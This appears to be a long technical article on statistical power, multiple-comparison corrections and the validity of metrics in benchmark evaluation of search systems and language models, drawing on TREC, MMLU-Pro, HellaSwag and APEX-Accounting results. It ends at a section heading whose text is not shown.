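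The number of queries needed also depends on the metric. Using data from past news searches, Sakai estimated how many queries a test collection needs to detect a gap of 0.05 between two systems. The estimates were 298 for average precision, 289 for nDCG, and 721 for nERR, which depends heavily on the first few relevant documents. They are deliberately cautious, because Sakai doubled the variance of a single system's scores instead of using paired differences. Like his confidence interval widths, they also don't account for how far apart each metric spreads the systems.

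The design that requires the least total work may have more items but less work on each. To detect a gap of 0.10 in average precision, a collection that pools the top 100 documents from each system needs 76 queries and about 55,600 relevance judgements. Pooling only the top ten makes the scores noisier, so the collection needs 101 queries, but it needs only about 9,700 judgements.

For small collections, a t-test needs slightly more items than the normal approximation gives. Sakai's formula corrects for this by adding 1.96²/2, or about 2 items, at an alpha of 0.05. To detect a gap of half a standard deviation with 80% power, the basic formula gives 31.4 items and the corrected one 33.3. Calculated directly, power is 79.5% with 33 items and 80.8% with 34, so the collection needs 34.

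### A mistake that halves the answer

Many power calculators are designed for two separate groups and measure the gap between two proportions by Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √0.65 − 2 arcsin √0.60 = 0.103

Kotawala describes a tempting shortcut that gives half the correct number of items. The calculator's result, 7.849/h² = 736, is multiplied by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the correlation, which gives 515. With 515 items, the power to detect the 5-point gap is about 51%, not 80%.

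Multiplying by 1 − 0.30 is correct, but the figure of 736 includes the variance of only one model. A difference between two models has the variance of both, so the starting figure should be 2 × 7.849/h² = 1,471. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right.

Kotawala attributes the 736 to Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the two-proportion function in R's pwr package. That looks wrong for pwr, whose two-proportion function includes the factor of two and gives 1,471. Its function for comparing one proportion with a fixed value gives 736, so the more likely error is choosing the wrong function. Readers can check a calculator by entering 65% and 60% as two separate groups, which should give about 1,470 per group.

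### How two public leaderboards measure up

Kotawala then applied the formula to published results, using each pair's observed gap as δ, and called a pair "unresolved" if the formula gave a larger number of items than the benchmark had. A pair is unresolved if its test statistic is below about 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value above 0.005. Significance requires only 1.96, so a pair with a statistic between the two is significant but unresolved.

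Kotawala compared every pair of five models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v1, a public ranking of open models. Each model had seven or eight billion parameters, and each pair was compared on four benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less and four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. Every larger gap was resolved. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of items required by 2.11 and raises the number of unresolved comparisons to 14.

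When a result is near the significance threshold, the conclusion can depend on which test is used. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark with 10,042 items, Gemma-7B alone answered 295 items correctly and Llama-3-8B alone answered 249, a gap of 0.46 percentage points in accuracy. McNemar's normal approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054, which fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. By the formula, 20,255 items are needed, about twice as many as the benchmark has.

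To check the formula, Kotawala chose three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points and repeatedly drew random item sets of the recommended size. McNemar's test found a significant difference in 80% to 83% of the sets, close to the target. With 20% fewer items, that share fell to between 69% and 72%.

The second leaderboard used MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 items. Kotawala compared models ranked next to each other among the ten best. The values in the column for 45 pairs are 2.14 times the number of items needed without correction.

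| Ranks | Gap (points) | p-value | Items needed | Corrected for 45 pairs | Clustered by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | below 0.001 | 1,697 | 3,640 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | below 0.001 | 778 | 1,670 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 34,092 | 73,100 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | below 0.001 | 433 | 930 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | below 0.001 | 5,787 | 12,400 | 39,009 |
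| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.7 million | 5.8 million | over 10 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | below 0.001 | 4,628 | 9,920 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.007 | 13,086 | 28,100 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 314,370 | 674,000 | over 1 million |

Without a correction, four of the nine pairs are unresolved, including the pair ranked 8 and 9, even though its p-value is 0.007. Kotawala notes that all four remain unresolved after correcting for all 45 pairs, which follows because a correction can only raise the number of items needed. The correction also makes the pair ranked 5 and 6 unresolved, bringing the total to five, because that pair now needs about 12,400 items, slightly more than the benchmark has. Its difference is still significant after the correction, since its p-value of about 0.00005 is far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011.

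Allowing for clusters within the 14 subjects raises the number of unresolved pairs to six of nine. The most striking change is for the models ranked 4 and 5, which are 6.6 points apart. Their gap varies so much between subjects that the number of items needed rises from 433 to 13,621. When Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times, five or six pairs were unresolved in all but one resample.

This adjustment treats the 14 subjects as a random draw from a larger population of subjects, which suits a claim about academic questions in general. If the claim is about new items from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, differences between subjects add no sampling error, and four of nine is the better count. The adjusted count also depends on how clusters are defined. Splitting each subject in half leaves five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty leaves nine.

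Kotawala also found that ignoring pairing would have multiplied the number of items needed by a median of 2.15 across the 40 comparisons from the first leaderboard. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller explicitly assumes a paired analysis.

### Power computed at the observed gap

Researchers often respond to a non-significant result by computing the test's power, using the observed gap as if it were the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this "observed power" adds nothing to the p-value, because each can be calculated from the other. At an alpha of 0.05:

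| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.016 | 67% |
| 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 91% |

A non-significant result therefore always comes with low observed power in this kind of test, so researchers can't use high observed power to argue that the two models are probably equal.

The same problem affects labels based on observed power. Sakai's *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes* reviewed 1,055 papers on search and found 133 that reported enough for a power calculation. It labelled experiments underpowered if their observed power was 50% or less. For a t-test, this is almost the same as a non-significant result, so the label can't distinguish an experiment that was too small from one that compared equally good systems. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test, but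 objects to rejecting every power calculation based on observed effects for that reason.

Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the resolution measure contains no information beyond the p-value. It is useful because it expresses the result as a number of items, which is easier to act on. But that number is very uncertain because it depends on the square of the observed gap. For the HellaSwag pair, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.003 to 0.91 points, so the number of items needed could be anything from about 5,100 to several hundred million. For planning, it is better to set δ in advance to the smallest gap that would matter to users.

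Models in an unresolved pair can also differ in accuracy. The models ranked 3 and 4 on MMLU-Pro differ by 0.10 points, and those ranked 6 and 7 differ by 0.08. The models ranked 3 and 4 disagree on only 52 items, and the 95% interval for their gap runs from −0.02 to 0.22 points. For most purposes they are equally accurate, so there is no practical reason to test them on more items. The models ranked 6 and 7 disagree on 2,888 items, and their interval runs from −0.79 to 0.96 points, so they could still differ by almost a point.

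Showing that two models are equivalent requires a separate test, whose null hypothesis is that the gap between them exceeds some margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates that showing a compressed model to be within 2 points of the original takes 2,164 items on MMLU but only 749 on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. MMLU needs more items because compression changes the outcome on about 14% of them, compared with 5% on GPQA. Both estimates are probably too low. They match a formula that gives 80% power to each of two tests, one to rule out a 2-point gain and one to rule out a 2-point loss. Two equally accurate models would pass both tests only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 3,000 items on MMLU.

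### Leaderboards that keep growing

When a new model joins a leaderboard of ten, it adds ten pairs to the existing 45. Correcting for all the pairs at each update makes the threshold stricter, so an old pair can lose its significance even though neither model's score has changed. The chance that at least one announcement was false also grows with each update, even if each update has a 5% family-wise error rate.

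Dividing the 5% among all the updates in advance solves this problem. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each update its own share, and the shares add up to no more than alpha. For example, the first ten models could use half of the 5%, and the kth new model could receive 1/(k(k + 1)) of the other half. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many models are added. Models added later face a stricter test. In Kotawala's example, comparing the twentieth model with the other 19 would take about 3,570 items, while a leaderboard planned for 20 models from the start would need 2,640.

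An analyst who checks the results repeatedly as models complete the items, and stops once a difference looks clear, is more likely to report a false positive, because every check is another chance for one. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results arrived. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

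Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate no matter how often the analyst checks the results. They work like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction of their current money on each item, betting that A will outscore B. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20 units, at any point, that is evidence at the 0.05 level that A is better.

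For the 62-to-38 pair, a gambler who stakes 10% each time multiplies the money by 1.1 on each of the 62 items that only A gets right and by 0.9 on each of the 38 that only B gets right, and finishes with 6.7 units. Even the best possible stake for this split, 24%, gives only 18.3 units, although the ordinary test gives p = 0.016.

Kotawala found that an anytime-valid threshold multiplies the required number of MMLU-Pro items by 2.15, which leaves five of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved. The threshold solves only the problem of repeated checks on a growing set of items, although Kotawala presents it as a remedy for leaderboards that keep adding models. When every model answers a fixed benchmark once, a new model adds comparisons but no data about the old pairs. Khosravi and Huo's method doesn't cover new models either, because it requires the set of models to be fixed in advance.

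Leaderboard maintainers can also run the models more times on the same items. Gao and colleagues tested ten models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and separated 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs. Their method compares the models' average performance on those particular problems, not on new ones, so extra runs can eventually separate models that differ only very slightly.

Adding items to a leaderboard changes the average it measures. Gao and colleagues therefore restart the test with fresh runs on the enlarged benchmark, and the old models have to answer the new items too.

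## Checking that the separated pairs are real and that the metric measures the right thing

A metric can separate every pair of models and still be useless. Webber and colleagues give the example of a metric that ranks systems by name. If the alphabetically first model always gets the highest score, the difference between two models is the same on every item and has a standard deviation of zero. Every pair then gets the smallest p-value the test allows. On 500 items, discriminative power would be 100% even after a Bonferroni correction.

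Sakai's lecture excludes this ranking by name because it defines a metric as depending only on a system's output and on reference data such as the correct answers. That definition still allows a metric that counts the words in each answer. If A's answers are 40 words longer than B's on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 100 words, z is 8.9 on 500 items. Sakai accepts that discriminative power measures consistency and doesn't show whether a metric measures what researchers want it to.

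The saving in items that Webber and colleagues value is still a good reason to prefer one metric to another, as long as researchers already have other reasons to trust both, since discriminative power can't establish that a metric is trustworthy. If two metrics both reflect the quality of an answer, the one that needs half as many items is the better choice.

### Repeating the comparison on other items

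A separated pair is more convincing if the difference recurs on different items. In 1998, Justin Zobel split the queries of one TREC collection into two equal sets and compared about 4,500 pairs of systems on both. According to Ferro and Sanderson, he found only seven pairs in which one system was significantly better on one set but no better on the other.

The swap rate counts reversals of order, regardless of significance. Buckley and Voorhees, in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, used it to compare metrics and to check the rule of thumb that an experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50. Precision over the first 1,000 documents was among the most stable metrics and precision at 10 among the least. When Sakai introduced discriminative power, precision over 1,000 documents ranked last among the metrics he compared. The two studies used different data, but the contrast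 suggests that "stability" can mean different things.

In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley extended the method by randomly splitting the queries fifty times. They estimated how often the order reverses for a given number of queries and a given gap between scores.

A real difference can easily fail to replicate. Suppose A's true lead in the 62-to-38 example is exactly the observed 4.8 points, and the models answer two new sets of 250 items each. The standard error on each set is 2.8 points, so the test has only 40% power. The difference will be significant on both sets 16% of the time and on exactly one 48% of the time.

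### Six possible outcomes

Ferro and Sanderson classify the results for a pair of systems on two sets of items by whether the difference is significant on each set and whether the same system leads on both. The last column gives the probabilities for the example above.

| Outcome | Significant on | Same system ahead on both sets? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agreement | Both sets | Yes | 16% |
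| Active disagreement | Both sets | No | Below 0.1% |
| Mixed agreement | One set | Yes | 44% |
| Mixed disagreement | One set | No | 4% |
| Passive agreement | Neither set | Yes | 31% |
| Passive disagreement | Neither set | No | 5% |

The three kinds of disagreement add up to the swap rate, about 8% here. Ferro and Sanderson also define a measure they call bias, which is meant to show how often a significant result on one set would not be confirmed on another:

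bias = 1 − AA / (AA + AD + MA/2 + MD/2)

The letters are the initials of the outcomes. Mixed outcomes count half because only one of the two sets gave a significant result.

For a single pair that truly differs, bias is almost exactly one minus the power of the test. If the test detects the difference with probability π on each set, active agreement has probability π² and the two mixed outcomes have total probability 2π(1 − π). The formula then reduces to 1 − π, which is 60% in the example. Too few items can therefore produce a high bias even when there are no Type I errors.

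### How many pairs survive a correction

Ferro and Sanderson applied this method to three TREC collections, with 1,000 random splits for each number of queries. The largest collection has 249 queries and 110 systems, which form 5,995 pairs. The table shows the average number of pairs in which the two systems differed significantly in nDCG on one set of queries.

| Queries in the set | Uncorrected t-tests | Bonferroni | Tukey's HSD |
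|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,254 | 0.5 | 327 |
| 10 | 2,223 | 24 | 701 |
| 25 | 3,361 | 889 | 1,432 |
| 50 | 4,042 | 1,869 | 2,104 |
| 125 | 4,721 | 3,159 | 3,134 |

With 125 queries, about two-thirds of the significant pairs remain significant after either correction. With five queries, Bonferroni leaves almost none, mainly because each t-test estimates a standard error from only five differences. The t-distribution then has such long tails that Bonferroni's threshold for 5,995 tests is a t-value of about 29, compared with 2.8 for a single test. Tukey's HSD largely avoids this problem by pooling the variation of all 110 systems into one estimate.

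On the other two collections, with 25 queries in each set, between 40% and 59% of the significant pairs remained after correction.

### Whether half the significant results are false

From these counts, Ferro and Sanderson conclude that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significant results in search experiments are probably Type I errors. The figure is roughly the share of significant pairs that disappeared after correction. But a correction removes real differences along with false ones, and a pair's loss of significance doesn't show that the two systems are equal.

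The counts rule out such a high error rate. Type I errors can occur only in pairs with no true difference, and an uncorrected test at 0.05 produces them for 5% of those pairs on average. Even if none of the 5,995 pairs truly differed, there would be about 300 errors, or 6% of the 4,721 significant results. For all of the roughly 1,600 pairs that lose significance after correction to be errors, about 32,000 pairs would need to have no true difference, which is more than five times the total number of pairs in the collection.

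A tighter limit comes from the pairs that were not significant. About 95% of equal pairs should be among them, and there were only 1,274, so at most about 1,341 pairs can be equal. Those would produce 67 errors, or 1.4% of the significant results. In general, if D is the uncorrected discriminative power,

share of false positives ≤ α(1 − D) / ((1 − α)D)

At an alpha of 0.05, the limit on the share of separated pairs that are false positives is about 5% when a metric separates half the pairs, 21% when it separates a fifth and 47% when it separates a tenth. Across Ferro and Sanderson's three collections, the limit never exceeds 10% on the largest sets of queries, both for all systems together and for comparisons within each group. The formula assumes that the test keeps to its intended error rate, and it describes an average over many sets of items. With a few models and one set of items, false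 positives tend to occur together, so their share could be much higher.

Otero and colleagues repeat the 40% to 50% figure in their introduction, but by their own loose standard, 590 of the 595 pairs in the Million Query data truly differed. That leaves only five pairs that could be equal, so false positives would be very rare.

The figure could be right in a different kind of research. Suppose a team makes 100 comparisons, 90 of them between equally good models, and detects about half of the ten real differences. It will get about 4.5 false positives and five true positives, so 47% of its significant findings will be false. Only about one comparison in ten would be significant, far fewer than in the TREC data.

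The blog post *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025) found that about 40% of papers at SIGIR, the main conference on search research, used significance tests but only 8% corrected for multiple comparisons. In a small sample of results from CHIIR, a related conference, 45% would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. This is good evidence that many published claims depend on leaving the correction out, though the 55% that would lose significance aren't necessarily false.

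Measuring the rate of false positives requires pairs known to be equal, which is why Urbano and colleagues used simulation. With language models, an analyst can instead run one model twice on the same items, with its usual randomness, and treat the two runs as different models. Over many such pairs, no more than about 5% should be significant without a correction. A higher rate would point to a fault in the scoring or the test. The check can't reveal every fault, because two runs of the same model don't differ in the way two different models do.

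### Results among similar systems

Ferro and Sanderson also found that significant results repeat less often when all the systems come from one group. Such systems are usually variants of a single design, which is also what research teams tend to compare in their papers. The table shows the bias under Tukey's HSD on the largest collection.

| Queries in each set | All 110 systems | Systems from one group |
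|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 98% |
| 25 | 18% | 93% |
| 50 | 14% | 71% |
| 75 | 12% | 48% |
| 125 | 9% | 22% |

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *How Do You Test a Test?* (2022), similarly reported that ANOVA was very consistent across a whole evaluation but "worryingly inconsistent" in some comparisons within a group.

Ferro and Sanderson see a substantial risk that such results are false positives. Low power is at least as likely an explanation. Variants of one system have similar scores, so a test is less likely to detect their differences on either set. A very high bias is consistent with both explanations. An uncorrected test would give a bias of about 98% for two equal systems, and any test with 2% power would give 98% for two different systems. In both cases, the practical advice is to use more items before relying on a small difference between similar models.

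Voorhees and Buckley found the opposite, with fewer reversals within groups than across a whole evaluation. Ferro and Sanderson suspect the comparison was uneven. The earlier study seems to have dropped the worst quarter of systems from the full set but not from the groups, and it combined gaps of the same size from different collections, where they may not mean the same thing.

Ferro and Sanderson also propose estimating the six probabilities for each pair, to help a team choose between systems. Their example is five systems from RMIT University, tested on 50 queries. The best two scored 0.719 and 0.714, and both were significantly better than the third, at 0.653. When the queries were split in half, the best system's lead over the third was significant on exactly one half in 76% of splits, compared with 46% for the second-best system. If the third system were in use, they would therefore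 consider replacing it with the second-best, because that improvement is more predictable.

That advice is doubtful, because a pair that is never significant on either half would have a figure of zero and look perfectly reliable. The best system's lead was never significant on both halves, and the second-best system's lead is smaller. The second-best system's lower figure probably means that its lead was more often significant on neither half. The confidence interval for each system's lead would be a better guide.

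The 76% also shows a limit of splitting a fixed set of queries. The two halves are not independent, because queries that favour one system in the first half are missing from the second. If they were independent, the chance that exactly one half gave a significant result couldn't exceed 50% for any pair. Ferro and Sanderson report that drawing the sets with replacement, which lets them overlap, made no real difference. This is true of most of their results, but for the RMIT systems with 25 queries in each set, bias fell from 44% to 30%.

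Among these five systems, Bonferroni found more significant differences than Tukey, which is unusual. Ferro and Sanderson attribute this mainly to Bonferroni's lower threshold, 0.618 compared with 0.786 for Tukey, but Tukey's statistic leaves out a factor of √2. On the same scale, Tukey's threshold is 0.556, which is lower than Bonferroni's. A more likely reason is that differences between related systems vary less than Tukey's pooled estimate implies.

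### How the choice of models changes the count

The same data show how much discriminative power depends on which models are compared. These are the shares of pairs that uncorrected t-tests separated on the largest query sets, for all pairs of systems and for pairs within the same group.

| Collection | Queries in the set | All pairs | Pairs within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Robust track | 125 | 79% | 61% |
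| 2017 Common Core track | 25 | 69% | 48% |
| 2018 Common Core track | 25 | 66% | 35% |

Both columns use the same metric, queries and test. The share of pairs separated across a whole evaluation therefore poorly predicts how often the metric will separate variants of one system.

Including weak models raises the share of pairs that a metric separates. Suppose a metric separates 10 of the 45 pairs formed by ten good models, or 22%. Adding three broken models that lose to all the others creates 33 more pairs, at least 30 of them easy to separate. Discriminative power rises to at least 40/78, or 51%, although the metric is no better at comparing good models.

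Easy pairs also make differences between metrics look smaller. If a second metric separates 14 of the original 45 pairs, its share without the broken models is 31%, nine points above the first metric's. With the broken models, its share is 56% and the first metric's is 51%, a lead of only five points. Webber and colleagues, who kept every system, note that a small change in discriminative power in their results can represent a large change in practice.

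Reporting the share of separated pairs for all models and then for the strongest half is more informative than the common remedy of dropping the worst quarter, which is an arbitrary cut-off. The analyst should choose the strongest half by a rule that doesn't favour either metric, such as keeping only models that both metrics place in the top half. If the metric is meant for comparing versions of one model, the most relevant share is the one calculated from such versions.

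### A metric that rewards rare documents

Discriminative power can also rise because a metric has started to measure something else. Türkmen, Lease and Kutlu (2023), in *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches*, wanted to reward systems that find relevant documents others miss. They changed precision by giving each relevant document a bonus for rarity:

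score = (1/k) × sum of (1 + w × rarity) over the relevant documents in the first k

rarity = 1 − (number of systems that retrieved the document / number of systems)

The weight w sets the size of the bonus, and when w = 0 the formula is ordinary precision. With 64 systems and w = 1, a relevant document that 60 systems found counts for 1.06, while a relevant document that only one system found counts for 1.98.

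They computed precision over the first 100 documents on four TREC collections and changed average precision in the same way. The table gives the number of pairs that Tukey's HSD separated at the 0.05 level, with w = 1 for the versions that reward rarity.

| Collection | Pairs | Precision | With rarity | Average precision | With rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-5 | 1,830 | 598 | 728 | 541 | 701 |
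| TREC-8 | 8,256 | 3,666 | 3,825 | 3,731 | 4,048 |
| Web Track 2014 | 406 | 218 | 213 | 211 | 214 |
| Deep Learning Track 2020 | 2,016 | 61 | 237 | 320 | 376 |

On the Deep Learning Track, rewarding rarity raises the share of pairs that precision separates from 3% to 12%. The effect is much smaller on TREC-8, and on the Web Track the share falls slightly. The new metrics were also more stable on all four collections when Türkmen and colleagues compared the systems on random halves of the queries. The new metrics therefore look like improvements by the usual statistical criteria.

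But the increase is not evidence that the metrics measure search quality better. Türkmen and colleagues acknowledge that users have no obvious reason to prefer a rare relevant document to a common one. In a sample that the researchers read, the rare documents tended to be less focused on the query. For a query about the latest developments in robotics, a document that few systems retrieved mentioned a diving robot that had filmed wreckage in a lake, while one that most systems retrieved was about robots in German industry. The researchers intend the metrics to encourage varied research, and rewarding unusual results may make sense for that purpose.

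A system's score also depends on which other systems take part. If a new system retrieves the same documents as A, those documents become less rare and A's score falls, although A's output hasn't changed. But the rankings on TREC-8 were very similar when Türkmen and colleagues computed rarity from smaller random groups of systems. The metrics still break Sakai's rule that a metric should depend only on the output and the reference data, unless the organisers fix the rarity values in advance and treat them as reference data.

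On the Deep Learning Track, ordinary average precision separates 320 pairs of systems, more than precision does with the full bonus, and it doesn't reward anything that users may not want. The bonus is therefore not the obvious choice on that track, even for separating more systems.

### Evidence that the metric is valid

The most direct evidence that a metric measures the right thing is that it agrees with people's preferences. In one kind of study that Sakai describes, a participant sees two outputs for the same query and chooses the better one. The metric is correct if it gives that output the higher score. Sakai uses the term predictive power for how often the metric is correct over many such pairs.

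Such studies often use paid online workers, who judge results for queries they didn't write and have no need for the answer. Sakai considers these studies a useful complement to discriminative power but not a substitute for real users. For technical benchmarks, experts are better judges, since other people may prefer a fluent but wrong answer.

Evaluators can combine experts' preferences between models with the count of separated pairs. Suppose experts compare the outputs of ten models without knowing which model produced them, and clearly prefer one model in 40 of the 45 pairs.

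| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 30 | 38 |
| Experts prefer the same model | 27 | 24 |
| Experts prefer the other model | 1 | 10 |
| Experts have no clear preference | 2 | 4 |

Metric 1 is the better choice unless there is reason to distrust the experts. Metric 2 has higher discriminative power (84% compared with 67%), but it contradicts the experts on ten pairs and correctly identifies fewer of the differences they see. The experts' preferences are also estimates from a sample of outputs, so a preference should count as clear only if it is statistically significant.

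Without human judges, researchers often compare a new metric's ranking of the systems with an established metric's, usually by Kendall's tau. Sakai notes that a very low correlation suggests that one of the metrics is wrong but doesn't identify which, and that a very high one suggests that the new metric is unnecessary. On the Deep Learning Track, the correlation between ordinary precision and the version that rewards rarity fell below 0.9, the traditional threshold for close agreement. This confirms that rewarding rarity changed what precision measures, but it doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

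Sakai's concordance test counts how often each of two metrics agrees with simpler metrics that capture basic requirements, using only the cases in which the two disagree. He applied it to searches with several possible meanings, where good results should be relevant and cover many of those meanings. The data had 50 queries and 17 systems, which gave 6,800 pairs of result lists. The metrics D♯-nDCG and ERR-IA disagreed on 1,106 of them. D♯-nDCG agreed with both precision and intent recall (the share of meanings covered) on 70% of those pairs, and ERR-IA did so on 29%.

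The test is only as good as the simpler metrics, and it can be circular. D♯-nDCG is a weighted average of intent recall and another metric, D-nDCG, so comparing it with intent recall partly compares it with itself. When D♯-nDCG and D-nDCG disagree, intent recall must have tipped the average the other way. D-nDCG can therefore never agree with intent recall in those cases, and it scores 0% in Sakai's results. Human preferences avoid this problem, as long as the judges don't see the metrics' scores.

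## Reporting which models can be told apart

Testing every pair of models produces a long list of p-values, which a report has to arrange to show which models differ and by how much. Models A to E from the first example can illustrate the usual ways of doing this. With Holm's correction, exact tests on their 500 items show significant differences for five of the ten pairs.

### Matrices of p-values and differences

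This table combines two common matrices. The cells above the diagonal contain the p-values after Holm's correction. The cells below it contain the column model's lead over the row model in percentage points, with a Bonferroni-corrected 95% interval.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.58 | 0.14 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| B | 2.4 (−2.4 to 7.2) | | 0.82 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
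| C | 4.0 (−1.1 to 9.1) | 1.6 (−3.2 to 6.4) | | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| D | 9.0 (3.3 to 14.7) | 6.6 (1.0 to 12.2) | 5.0 (−0.6 to 10.6) | | 0.82 |
| E | 10.0 (4.2 to 15.8) | 7.6 (2.0 to 13.2) | 6.0 (0.3 to 11.7) | 1.0 (−3.3 to 5.3) | |

The five separated pairs are also the five whose intervals exclude zero, although Holm can sometimes separate a pair whose Bonferroni interval includes zero. The intervals are more informative than the p-values because they also show how large a difference could be. Neither A nor B is separated from C, but A could be up to 9 points better than C, and B only about 6.

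Some papers replace the numbers with colours. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) tested models on idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic. In their matrices, colour shows which model did better and by how much, and a dash marks differences that are not significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Readers can see the pattern easily but can't recover the p-values to try a different correction.

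R'baiti and colleagues found more significant differences between models when the expressions appeared in sentences than when they appeared alone, and suggest that testing expressions in context distinguishes the models better. But they had 1,801 sentences and only 423 expressions on their own, and the larger sample would by itself roughly halve the standard errors. Most of the sentences also come in sets of up to four that share an expression, so they are not independent. A fairer comparison would use one sentence per expression.

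### Groups that overlap

A shorter report lists the groups of models in which no pair is separated. In the example, these are {A, B, C}, {C, D} and {D, E}. Tables often show the groups by giving each one a letter, so two models are separated only if they share no letter.

| Model | Score | Groups | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | a | 1–3 |
| B | 83.6% | a | 1–3 |
| C | 82.0% | a, b | 1–4 |
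| D | 77.0% | b, c | 3–5 |
| E | 76.0% | c | 4–5 |

The groups are consistent, even though C is separated from E while D is separated from neither. "Not separated" means that the gap is too small for the test to detect, not that the models are equal, and two such gaps can add up to one that is large enough to detect. C leads D by 5 points and D leads E by 1, so C leads E by 6, just enough to be significant. If C and E really differ, D must differ from at least one of them, but the data don't show which.

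A group of models that can't be told apart can also skip a model in the ranking. If the top two models are versions of the same model, they may disagree on so few items that a 2-point gap between them is significant, while a 3-point gap between the leader and an unrelated model is not. Letters can show that the leader and the unrelated model belong to the same group, but a bar drawn beside the ranked list can't, because it would also cover the model between them.

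The last column gives each model's range of possible ranks. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. With Bonferroni's intervals, all the ranges are correct at once at least 95% of the time, but Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't guarantee this. Rank ranges are easy to read, but they lose information about pairs. For example, the ranges for A and D overlap because either model could be third, even though the difference between them is significant.

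### Greedy clusters

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs annual translation contests, sorts entries into clusters that don't overlap. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, describe the method, which is greedy in the sense that it never revises an earlier decision:

1. Put the highest-scoring entry in the first cluster.
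2. Go down the ranking, adding each entry to the current cluster unless it differs significantly from one already there.
3. When an entry does differ, start a new cluster with it and continue.

Suppose only C, D and E take part, with the same test results as before. C starts the first cluster, and D joins it because the test doesn't separate them. E differs significantly from C, so it starts a second cluster. D and E are now in different clusters, although they are only 1 point apart and the test doesn't separate them either. C and D are 5 points apart but share a cluster.

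Starting from the bottom of the ranking would instead put D and E together and leave C alone. If A and B are added at the top, A, B and C form the first cluster, and D starts the second because it differs from A, which separates C from D. Cluster boundaries therefore depend on where the procedure starts and which other models are included. Thompson and colleagues repeat the contest organisers' warning that entries in different clusters may be statistically indistinguishable, and they found several such cases in their own results.

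Two entries in the same cluster never differ significantly, so clusters can be misleading only about entries in different clusters. Overlapping groups avoid this problem and need only one more column in the table.

### Thirty-four of 36 pairs in APEX-Accounting

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 160 accounting tasks. Experts wrote a list of pass/fail criteria for each task, and a model's score is the share it met, averaged over three runs. The researchers ran paired t-tests on the task scores for all 36 pairs of models. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 34 pairs differed significantly.

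The two exceptions are pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Muse Spark 1.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 5.1, and GLM-5.2 led Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.4. The possible ranks of the nine models, in order, are therefore 1, 2–3, 2–3, 4, 5–6, 5–6, 7, 8 and 9.

Three of the 34 separated pairs passed only narrowly, including the top two models, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, which are 3.8 points apart. Holm's method would probably not have separated these three pairs. The smallest of their uncorrected p-values would have to be at most 0.01, which for a gap of 3.8 points requires a standard error below about 1.5 points. The two published intervals for neighbouring models imply larger standard errors, of 1.8 and 2.0 points.

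The t-tests also treat the 160 tasks as independent, but the tasks are clustered by company. There are ten invented companies with 16 tasks each, and tasks about the same company share files. If the paired differences for tasks from one company had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would be 58% larger and all three narrow results would lose significance.

The result for the top two models changes when the metric is whether a model fully solved a task in at least one of eight attempts. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 18 tasks that Claude Fable 5 never did, and Claude Fable 5 solved 16 that Muse Spark 1.1 never did. An exact McNemar test on these counts gives p = 0.86, so the difference is not significant.

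A significant difference also applies only to tasks selected in the same way. The benchmark's builders kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for three models, two of which are on the leaderboard (Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have lowered those two models' scores, but doubt that it explains the ranking. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove this kind of bias.

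### Three identical p-values on MMLU

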